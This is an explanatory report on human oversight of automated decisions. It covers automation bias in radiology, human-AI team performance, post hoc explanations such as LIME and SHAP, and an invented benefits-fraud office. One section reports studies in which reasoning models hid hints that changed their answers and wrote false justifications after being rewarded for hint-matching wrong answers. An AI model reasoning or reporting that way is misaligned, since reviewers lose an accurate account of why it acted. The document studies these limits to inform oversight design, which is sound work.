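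The officer who signs all 650 flagged cases is formally working in the first pattern, but Van Diggelen and colleagues would not count this as control unless the officer also had the accurate picture. Fitting a pattern therefore doesn't establish that an arrangement provides control, but a buyer can use the patterns to decide what to check for in each one.

### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens to people in automated factories and power plants. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates everything possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer couldn't automate, an arbitrary collection that often includes the hardest ones. They may also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

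Automation removes the practice operators need. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may no longer be good at controlling the plant. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. They also need to know what the plant is doing now. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this, and something is already wrong when they start.

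Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge pointed out that a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. If the computer uses more information and more exact rules than a person can follow, the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". One remedy is to make the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow, even if other methods are more efficient.

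The invented office has the same problem in a milder form. Before it had the tool, its officers handled all kinds of claims and learned what an ordinary late form looks like. Now they see only suspicious files, where fraud is about 12 times as common as among all claims. A real office has to test how much skill its reviewers lose this way.

Unlike an operator facing a failing reactor, an officer handling a benefits claim can take a day over it and telephone the claimant. Officers can't redo the computer's calculation, but the office needs them to find the facts that the computer doesn't have.

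### When two do better than one

Many people expect a person and a machine together to do better than either alone. Researchers call this complementary performance. If H is the result of the person alone, A the result of the system alone and T the result of the two together, on the same cases and the same measure, then performance is complementary when

T > max(H, A)

A weaker standard, T > H, requires only that the person does better with the system than without it. Many studies report only this comparison. It is easy to meet when the system is better than the person, because the person can improve just by copying it.

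*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 comparisons from 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. It expresses differences in standard deviations because the experiments used different measures. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23.

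The average combines two opposite patterns. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One of the experiments found both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both tasks. People sorting birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

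This result is uncomfortable for human oversight, because organisations tend to bring in a system when they think it's better than their staff. But it comes mostly from one design, since in more than 95% of the cases the AI gave an answer and the person then made the final decision, so both did the whole task. Only three experiments assigned each party its own part in advance. They showed a small average gain of 0.22 over the better party alone, which could easily be chance.

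*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies and extract the numbers. It covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons had a result for the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. Better models had not closed the gap. Results were better by both standards when people and AI had separate sub-tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the benefit of dividing the work as a hypothesis, since the studies that did so may also have differed in other ways.

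Both reviews measure performance on tasks that researchers chose. If the law bars a benefits office from letting the system decide alone, T > H is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to buy it. The office should still measure A to learn whether its officers make the system's results worse.

### The most accurate model and the best partner

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that choosing the most accurate system, as buyers usually do, can be a mistake. They use a simple model of a person who can either accept a recommendation or solve the case without it.

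A correct decision earns one point and a wrong one costs β points. Solving the case costs the person λ points of effort, and accepting is free. The person solves cases correctly with probability a, and the system is right with probability p, which it reports honestly as its confidence. The expected scores are:

- accept: p − (1 − p)β
- solve: a − (1 − a)β − λ

A rational person accepts when the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

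p ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

Suppose the person never makes a mistake when solving a problem (a = 1), a wrong decision loses one point, and solving the problem loses half a point. The person then accepts the system's answer whenever the system is at least 75% confident. If a wrong decision loses four points, the threshold rises to 90%.

Below the threshold, the person ignores the recommendation, so it doesn't matter whether it is right. A developer could therefore let the model get worse on hard cases, which the person will solve anyway, if this made it more confident and correct on easier ones. Bansal and colleagues trained a model this way on data they invented to illustrate the point. Its accuracy fell from 86% to about 69%, but the expected score of person and model together rose.

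The results on real data were much weaker. The researchers trained two kinds of model on each of four sets of records, which covered German loans, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The expected score rose in six of the eight cases, but it relies on the model's own confidence. When the researchers counted points for decisions that turned out right or wrong, the score fell in all eight. The experiments also used a formula in place of a person, and the formula never misjudged the model's confidence. So the argument that a more accurate model isn't always more useful is sound, but the experiments don't show that a developer can gain much from it in practice.

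The invented office can use the 75% threshold without retraining anything. Only 25% of flags are right, so an officer with these costs should never accept one without reading the claim. Of the 9,350 unflagged claims, 9,310 (99.6%) are correctly cleared, so it makes sense to pay them unread.

### When the advice is wrong

In practice, people don't apply the threshold like this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

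Radiologists at all levels of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got 20% right, moderately experienced ones 25%, and even very experienced ones only 46%.

*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the readers believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but there was no real AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to earn the readers' trust. The figures also compare images with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how the same readers would have done with no suggestion.

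A newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), tracked the eyes of ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI, then judged the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas. Of the 14 cancers that the software missed, the median reader found 71% without it and 39% with it. The readers also moved their eyes to new points on these images slightly less often when they used the software.

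Among 14 healthy women whom the software had wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared 39% with the software and 21% without it. Perhaps experts can catch a wrong mark more easily than a missing one because a wrong mark gives them something definite to examine. The median reading time also rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

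False alarms can mislead people with less experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel, inexperienced readers called the scan normal 23% of the time, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers called it normal 63% of the time either way. The samples were small, with 30 readings per group in each condition.

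Another eye-tracking study suggests why the same support can both help and harm. Twelve radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and were more accurate with AI than without it, according to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025). *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that with AI they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the software has marked the right area, but if the cancer is elsewhere, the radiologist spends less time looking at it.

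### The Swedish screening trial

These experiments contain far more wrong advice than clinicians would see in practice. Taib and colleagues deliberately included 28 cases that the software got wrong among the 60 in their study. The best evidence on ordinary use comes from a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

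Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European screening programmes. In the AI group described in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

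Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. An earlier analysis found that radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do with AI. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which screening may have missed, were 12% less common with AI, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) repeats the 12% reduction, but the trial established only that AI support was not worse on this measure by more than the 20% margin set in advance.

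This is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole, drawn from real patients and a real product. It doesn't contradict the experiments on wrong advice, because a programme can find more cancers overall while its radiologists miss more of the few that the software misses. It also doesn't show complementary performance, because the software didn't decide alone in any group.

The trial cannot show whether the radiologists had meaningful control, because detection rates would have been just as good if the radiologists had simply agreed with excellent software. To find out, researchers would have to look at the cases where the software was wrong and see whether the radiologists had the means to notice the error.

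People still had control elsewhere in the system. They chose which score would send an examination to a second reader, and a controlled trial then tested the result. This is van Diggelen's third pattern, except that people here could foresee the results much better than most managers can. It would be strange for a patient to insist on a programme in which radiologists could better explain each decision over one that found more cancers. Control is one aim among several, and a hospital can rightly give up some of it for better detection as long as it doesn't claim that the radiologist checked everything.

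Another way to divide the work leaves more of the radiologists' judgement untouched. In a different Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI acted as a third reader, and the two radiologists didn't see its results. If its score was above a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had picked it out. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. The software could flag extra cases but couldn't draw the radiologists' attention away from anything during the first reading. This approach saves less work, because two people still read every image.

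### What review adds in the invented office

Suppose the officers in this invented example read all 650 flagged files and clear 40% of the 490 honest claimants and 10% of the 160 fraudulent ones. They would clear 196 honest claimants and 16 fraudulent ones.

| | Tool alone | Tool and officers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants who lose their payment | 490 | 294 |
| Frauds caught | 160 | 144 |
| Frauds missed, including the 40 never flagged | 40 | 56 |
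| Share of stopped payments that are frauds | 25% | 33% |

The officers are exercising some judgement. If they had cleared the same number of files at random, they would have released about 160 honest people and 52 fraudsters. They meet the standard of the ResQu model, which requires a person to have some causal responsibility for the outcomes.

Whether the review is an improvement depends on how much worse the office considers a missed fraud than a wrongly stopped payment. If the office counted them equally, it would reach the absurd conclusion that it should pay everybody, since that makes only 200 mistakes, compared with 350 for the tool with officers and 530 for the tool alone. If a missed fraud is at least about twice as bad, using the tool with officers is better than paying everybody. If it is more than about 12 times as bad, the tool does better without the officers, because they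 release only about 12 honest people for each fraudster they release. Between those values, the review is worth having, before counting the officers' salaries.

Most people who have imagined losing their income over a mistake would consider twelve to one a good rate. But the office is paying people to read 650 files and change 212 decisions, and it should compare this with cheaper options, such as raising the score at which the tool flags a claim. If a higher threshold caught 144 frauds and flagged fewer than 294 honest claimants, the office would get better results without any review, and could no longer justify the officers by the mistakes they prevent.

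Without the tool, officers who read 650 claims picked at random would come across about 13 frauds. The tool and the officers divide the work, though nobody planned it that way: the tool selects the files worth reading, and the officers recognise some of the honest claimants among them.

The officers still confirm 60% of the wrong flags, and a claimant whose payment stopped after a review may find it harder to get a hearing than one flagged only by the system. The office should sample these 294 cases to find out what information would have cleared them. If that information was in the file, the officers needed more time or a better view of the evidence. If only the claimant had it, reading the file more carefully would not have helped.

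## Why an explanation added afterwards does not give control

In the invented office, the officers read every flagged file and still confirmed 294 of the 490 wrong flags. A plausible remedy is to show them why the tool flagged each claim. Liu and Xu call interpretability the basis of meaningful human control, because people can intervene effectively only if they understand how a system reaches its decisions. The remedy also takes little work, because a supplier can add explanations to almost any model without changing it.

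The explanation a supplier adds is usually post hoc, meaning that a separate method generates it after the system has produced its output. Such explanations help people who are looking for faults in a system, but they are much less useful to an officer deciding a single claim.

### How LIME explains one flag

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It works on any model because it needs only the inputs and the outputs. A model may be too complicated to describe as a whole, but close to one particular case a simple formula may behave in nearly the same way. LIME finds that formula in five steps:

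1. Describe the case by features that a person can understand, each either present or absent.
2. Make variations of the case by removing some of the features, and run the model on each variation.
3. Give each variation a weight, which is larger the closer the variation is to the real case.
4. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the features, to the model's outputs.
5. Show the user the features and their weights in the formula.

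In the fourth step, LIME looks for the formula g that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is one of the variations, f(z) is the model's score for it, g(z) is the formula's score, and π(z) is the weight for its closeness. A limit on the number of features keeps the formula short enough to read.

Suppose the invented tool gives the hospital patient's claim a score of 80. The form was three weeks late, the claimant had a new bank account, and the rent had gone up. The tool uses a simple rule that neither the officer nor LIME has access to. Every claim starts with 20 points, and a higher rent adds 10. A late form and a new account together add 50 points, but either one alone adds nothing.

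Three features, each kept or removed, give eight variations. LIME removes a feature by replacing it with its ordinary value, such as a form that arrived on time. In this example, each removal divides the variation's weight by four.

| Late form | New account | Higher rent | Tool's score | Weight | Formula's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 80 | 1 | 78 |
| yes | yes | no | 70 | 1/4 | 68 |
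| yes | no | yes | 30 | 1/4 | 38 |
| no | yes | yes | 30 | 1/4 | 38 |
| yes | no | no | 20 | 1/16 | 28 |
| no | yes | no | 20 | 1/16 | 28 |
| no | no | yes | 30 | 1/16 | −2 |
| no | no | no | 20 | 1/64 | −12 |

The best formula starts at −12 and adds 40 for the late form, 40 for the new account and 10 for the higher rent. The officer sees only the last three numbers, probably as coloured bars. For the real claim the formula gives 78, close to the tool's score of 80. It is less accurate for variations that differ more from the claim, and for some it gives negative scores, which the tool could never give. Real cases have many more features, so LIME tries a random sample of variations, often thousands, instead of all of them.

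SHAP, a related method, uses a rule from game theory to divide a score among the features. It would give 25 points each to the late form and the new account and 10 to the rent if it started from a claim with none of the three. A language model can also explain a flag in prose, but it generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text, so a fluent explanation is not evidence of how the flag was computed.

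### Where the explanation and the tool differ

An officer who sees "late form: +40" will reasonably conclude that lateness counts heavily against a claimant. In this tool, lateness adds no points unless the bank account is also new. SHAP's figures would mislead the officer in the same way, because neither list shows that the points depend on both conditions together.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no explanation added afterwards can match the model perfectly. If one did, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

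An explanation can predict a model's outputs well while relying on different features from the model. American courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks this conclusion was unjustified, because COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and similar facts, which are correlated with race in the data. Rudin would call such formulas "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, because they describe trends in the outputs and may reveal nothing about how the model produced them.

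The mismatch is a good reason for caution, but engineers can measure its size. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on models simple enough that they knew which features mattered, and LIME found more than 90% of those features. They also point out that LIME can estimate how well its formula fits the variations, so a supplier could show officers that figure. They concede that no weighted sum will fit if the model behaves irregularly even close to the case. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting has its own sources of uncertainty. An office that buys explanations should therefore ask for the fit on each claim and treat bars shown without it as unverified.

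### A true explanation of a wrong flag

Suppose the supplier solves all of this and shows the officer the exact rule. The officer now knows why the claim scored 80, but still doesn't know whether the claimant committed fraud. The explanation is accurate, because the form was late and the account was new, but the flag is still wrong.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give a similar example, in which a model wrongly classes a film review as positive. The explanation highlights a sentence that does praise the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. Fok and Weld call such cases "plausible but wrong" and think they are common, because a model's errors usually have a credible reason. A model can also be right although its explanation looks odd, and a reviewer who rejects the answer for that reason makes a new mistake.

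Heat maps colour the parts of an image that mattered most to a model, but they do not show how the model used those parts. Rudin shows one photograph of a dog with two heat maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and the two maps look almost the same.

An explanation of the tool also can't include a fact the tool never had. Rudin notes that COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is. Judges have to factor that in themselves, and many may not know this. In the invented office, the missing fact is the hospital stay, the only fact that would have cleared the claimant. LIME, SHAP and the exact rule would all leave it out.

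### What reviewers do with explanations

Most systems show the recommendation and its explanation together, before the reviewer has looked at the case. Fok and Weld cite several experiments in which this timing anchored people to the machine's answer, so that they didn't move far enough away from it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes research finding that people also tend to treat an explanation as a general sign that the system is competent, without judging its content. If reviewers react this way, an explanation will persuade them about as well when the system is wrong as when it is right.

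Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this on three tasks with 1,626 online workers. Two tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and the third was to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Earlier experiments had mostly used systems much better than the participants, who could improve just by agreeing with them. Bansal and colleagues instead chose cases on which the system was about as accurate as people, 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. They also paid a bonus that nobody could earn on the reviews by agreeing with the system every time.

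Some participants saw the system's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either a set of phrases that LIME had picked out or a phrase that one of the researchers had chosen. People alone were right 82% of the time on the beer reviews. They reached 89% with the answer and the confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights, a difference that chance could easily produce. Explanations gave no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

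The overall figures combine two effects that nearly cancelled out. Explaining the system's chosen answer helped participants when the answer was correct. When it was wrong, participants who saw the explanation did worse on the beer reviews and logic questions than those who saw only the system's confidence. On the book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong. Most people could spot the system's mistakes there unaided, which may have taught them to be careful.

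The models in this experiment are long out of date, but its finding about explanations has become more relevant. In 2020 the researchers could find no program able to write sensible explanations for the logic questions, so a person wrote them. Participants who read these explanations did no better than those who saw only a confidence figure. Language models can now write such explanations easily, but this result gives little reason to expect that better-written ones will solve the problem.

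Other experiments mostly found the same. Fok and Weld list 29 results on AI explanations, including two from Bansal and colleagues and one on fraud detection. In 21 of them, people and the system together did no better than whichever was better alone. In three more, they did better, but they also did so without the explanations. That leaves only five results in which the explanations may have helped, and the reason they did so matters to anyone designing a screen.

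Explanations might still protect reviewers if the flaw in the system were obvious. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (University of Michigan, 2023) reports a randomised study in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease. They assessed two patients without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model, and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps as explanations.

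| | Change from the clinicians' 73% accuracy alone, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps for the biased models clearly highlighted irrelevant areas, such as bones whose low density is a sign of age. Showing them recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points, and the true effect could be anything from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 better. Clinicians know that pneumonia is in the lungs, so they didn't lack medical knowledge. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heat map and what it shows about the model. A busy doctor can't tell from a coloured patch over a collarbone that the model is estimating the patient's age.

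The clinicians judged descriptions on a screen, with no patient to examine, and the bias was cruder than most real ones. A subtler bias would probably be harder to see in a heat map, which makes the result more worrying. The lack of a patient is the more important limit, because a doctor at the bedside might find the error by examining the patient, but that would not show that the heat map had helped.

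### The reasoning that a language model writes down

Many language models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Because this text comes first, it isn't strictly post hoc, and the model may use it to reach the answer. If it were complete, a reviewer could read how the system arrived at a recommendation without LIME.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is complete by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to the hinted answer, which shows that the hint influenced it, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment,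 the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched hints. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, and they often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer.

Both of those models are now old. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the same kind of test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. Depending on the model, the models mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed the answer. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

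A reviewer usually sees the final answer and perhaps a short justification, while the longer reasoning stays hidden or unread. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared the reasoning with the answer in 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in another 11.8% they appeared in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have found no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, followed a misleading hint in 819 cases. None of its answers in those cases contained words related to the hint, although 93% of its reasoning texts did.

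Whether the answer mentioned the hint also depended on the type of hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, in 58.8% of cases the model mentioned it in both its reasoning and its answer. When the hint was information the model was not supposed to have, in 62.7% of cases the model mentioned it only in its reasoning. The answers therefore most often left out the influences that a reviewer most needs to check.

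Young searched for keywords such as "professor" or "leaked", which can miss a paraphrase or catch a word unrelated to the hint. The choice of automatic classifier can also shift such rates by up to 30 percentage points, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the gap between the two texts.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test. A short text can't record everything that happens in a large network, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. They applied other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test. One replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed, and another removed individual reasoning steps from the model's parameters. For some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful texts passed one of these tests. They also let models answer the same question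 many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it rose to almost 90% for one model, but stayed below 50% for two others. More attempts hardly helped when the hints were hidden data or visual marks.

An omission doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is false, but that makes little difference to a reviewer. Suppose an office had a language model write a note on each claim. For one claim, a new bank account was the deciding factor, but the note mentioned only a late form. The officer would ask about the form and never about the account, even though nothing in the note was false.

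An office can use a model's written reasoning as a lead to follow up, but not as a record of why the system recommended something. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks studied. Newer results are better. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that models trained to reason at length describe the cues that influenced them much more reliably than ordinary models do. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion but doesn't treat the problem as solved.

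### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, give a reason why so many experiments found no benefit from explanations. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting it. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as the task itself, they may as well accept the answer or do the task alone. For example, someone guessing the calories in a photographed meal gains little from a list of guesses for each ingredient, because checking the list is just as hard.

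Five studies tested whether explanations reduce overreliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong answers from an AI. The 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. On hard mazes, which were laborious to solve but easy to check, the explanation reduced overreliance, and more so when it was easier to read. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct one paid more. So overreliance is partly a choice that a designer can influence. However, the mazes had only one correct solution, and no participant's livelihood depended on the answer.

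Fok and Weld generalize from results like these, arguing that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. A highlighted path through a maze does this because anyone can trace it to the exit. So does a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace. On this view, whether the explanation matches the model's computation hardly matters for a single decision, since a path that leads to the exit is correct however the system found it.

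In Fok and Weld's table, explanations helped in five results, and those are the only five in which the explanation allowed verification. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the outcomes were known. One of the five, a trivia quiz, also appears in the earlier paper by Bansal and colleagues, who counted it as a study in which the system alone would have done better. The theory still fits the evidence better than the idea that explanations help in general, and it gives builders something to aim for.

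Fraud is hard to verify because the file doesn't directly show whether a claimant meant to deceive. But parts of the question are easy to check. If a flag came with the form's due date, the date it arrived, and the letter in which the claimant explained the delay, the officer could settle in a minute whether the form was late and see the claimant's reason. An officer could often show in this way that a flag was wrong, but only rarely that it was right. That would still be useful in an office where three flags in four are wrong. LIME's bars don't provide this evidence, so an officer who reads "+40" still has to find the letter.

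### Finding the snow before use

LIME's best-known success concerned a classifier as a whole, and nobody had to decide an individual case. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the model learned to recognise snow. They then showed its answers on ten new photographs to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight answers were right, but the model called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky.

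At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the model, and 12 named snow as something it might be using. Then the researchers showed them the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which left visible only the parts of each photograph that the model had relied on, mostly snow. After that, three students trusted the model and 25 named snow.

The study was small, the flaw was planted, and the students knew what such flaws look like. Still, its result differs from that of the X-ray study, where the heat maps also exposed an irrelevant feature but hardly helped. The researchers asked the students whether the model was any good and let them compare ten cases side by side, whereas the clinicians had to diagnose one patient at a time with the model's answer already in front of them.

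Ribeiro and colleagues found a less artificial flaw in a model that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into Christian and atheist ones. The model scored 94% on a standard test, but LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared almost only in the atheist group. On religious web pages from elsewhere, it was right only 57% of the time. In another test, people with no training in machine learning read explanations and marked words that the model should ignore. After three rounds of marking and retraining, the models did much better on the web pages. The marking took a total of just under 11 minutes for each finished model.

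The invented office could give this job to its most experienced officers before it switches the tool on. They would look at explanations for a varied set of old claims, including many wrong flags, and ask whether the features make sense as signs of fraud. If late forms and new accounts kept turning up together, somebody would surely remember that people who leave hospital or a violent partner often have both. The explanations can be imperfect, because the officers can test any suspicion on the tool directly. At this stage, a manager can also still act on what they find by changing the tool or refusing to buy it.

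### Models simple enough to read

Rudin proposes using models that people can read instead of explaining complicated ones afterwards. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. According to Rudin, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests equally well. Long questionnaires also introduce errors. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain a mistake.

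Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least where the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, Rudin found that the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the results let the team correct faults in the data, which improved the predictions far more. Ribeiro and colleagues are less confident that simple models suit every task, and regard a formula with five to ten features as unsuitable for text. Rudin adds that suppliers have a commercial reason to resist simple models, because a company that charges for each prediction can't easily charge for three rules that fit on a card.

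Benefit claims consist mostly of meaningful facts in a table, so the invented office is the kind of buyer Rudin has in mind. If the supplier had published the rule in the example, anyone could see that a late form counts only together with a new account, and that hospital stays don't count. A manager could compare the rule with benefits law, and a programmer could change it on the day the law changed. Publishing the rule helps meet both the tracking and tracing conditions more reliably than any post hoc explanation.

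A readable model would not make officers much better at catching wrong flags. Fok and Weld cite two studies in which people who worked with readable models decided no better than people who worked with explanations added afterwards. A readable rule is still a description of the system, and it can be perfectly clear but right only one time in four. The office should therefore ask for a readable model and accept a more complicated one only if the supplier proves that it does better on old claims. It should expect the benefit to come more from managers, auditors and claimants being able to read the model than from the officer's daily work.

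### Knowing why without being able to act

An officer who understands a flag completely and is sure it is wrong still needs a way to act on that knowledge. Suppose a screen beside the light bulb in Horowitz and Scharre's example explained each time why the light had come on. The person at the button would know more, but if they had orders to press it regardless, they would have no more control. Liu and Xu make interpretability the basis of control, but they also require that a doctor who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion can change it, and that the change takes effect.

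In the invented office, this means an officer can remove the lateness from a score, write down why, and keep the payment running without anyone's permission. An explanation doesn't give the officer any of these powers, and an office could buy an excellent explanation tool without providing them. This is tempting because adding bars to a screen costs less than giving officers authority and time.

The claimant can make better use of the explanation than the officer, because the claimant has facts that the tool lacks. If the letter says only "the system identified a risk", the hospital patient has nothing to answer. If it gives the late form and the new bank account as the reasons, the patient knows to send proof of the hospital stay. If the office then treats the form as if it had arrived on time, the score falls from 80 to 30. An explanation that wrongly gave the higher rent as the reason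 would lead the patient to appeal on a point that could lower the score only to 70. So an explanation for a claimant has to be faithful, even if, by Fok and Weld's argument, it need not be for an officer making a single decision.

The officer can use the same letter if the claimant's reply arrives before the money stops. At the moment of decision, asking the claimant a question helps the office more than adding another bar to the screen. The screen can also hide the recommendation until the officer has recorded a judgement, or present evidence for and against fraud without recommending anything. These designs change what the officer does before deciding, whereas adding an explanation to a finished recommendation does not.

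## Designs that make the person reason about the case

Designs that change what the officer does before deciding have reduced overreliance in several experiments, but how much they help depends on how often the advice is wrong.

### Judging before the advice arrives

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes the reviewer think before accepting advice. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist, a pause before a diagnosis or a requirement to rule out an alternative interrupts a doctor's quick judgement. According to studies cited in *To Trust or to Think*, such steps improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases does.

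The same paper tested three versions with an AI system:

- **Judge first.** The person records a decision, then sees the advice and may change the decision. Someone whose answer differs from the system's should want to know why.
- **Wait.** The screen displays a message that the AI is processing, and the advice appears after 30 seconds. The person has time to form a view to compare it with.
- **Ask.** The advice stays hidden until the person clicks a button. People sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for, and may read it more carefully if they did.

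The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI system recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately, some went through a forcing step, and some had no AI.

| Picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice after a forcing step |
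|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the success rate when the advice was wrong, but people who had never seen the advice still did much better on those meals. Across all meals, forcing made no significant difference. The three versions of forcing did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one.

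Participants found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. An office that lets its staff vote on which design to use may therefore choose the one that protects claimants least.

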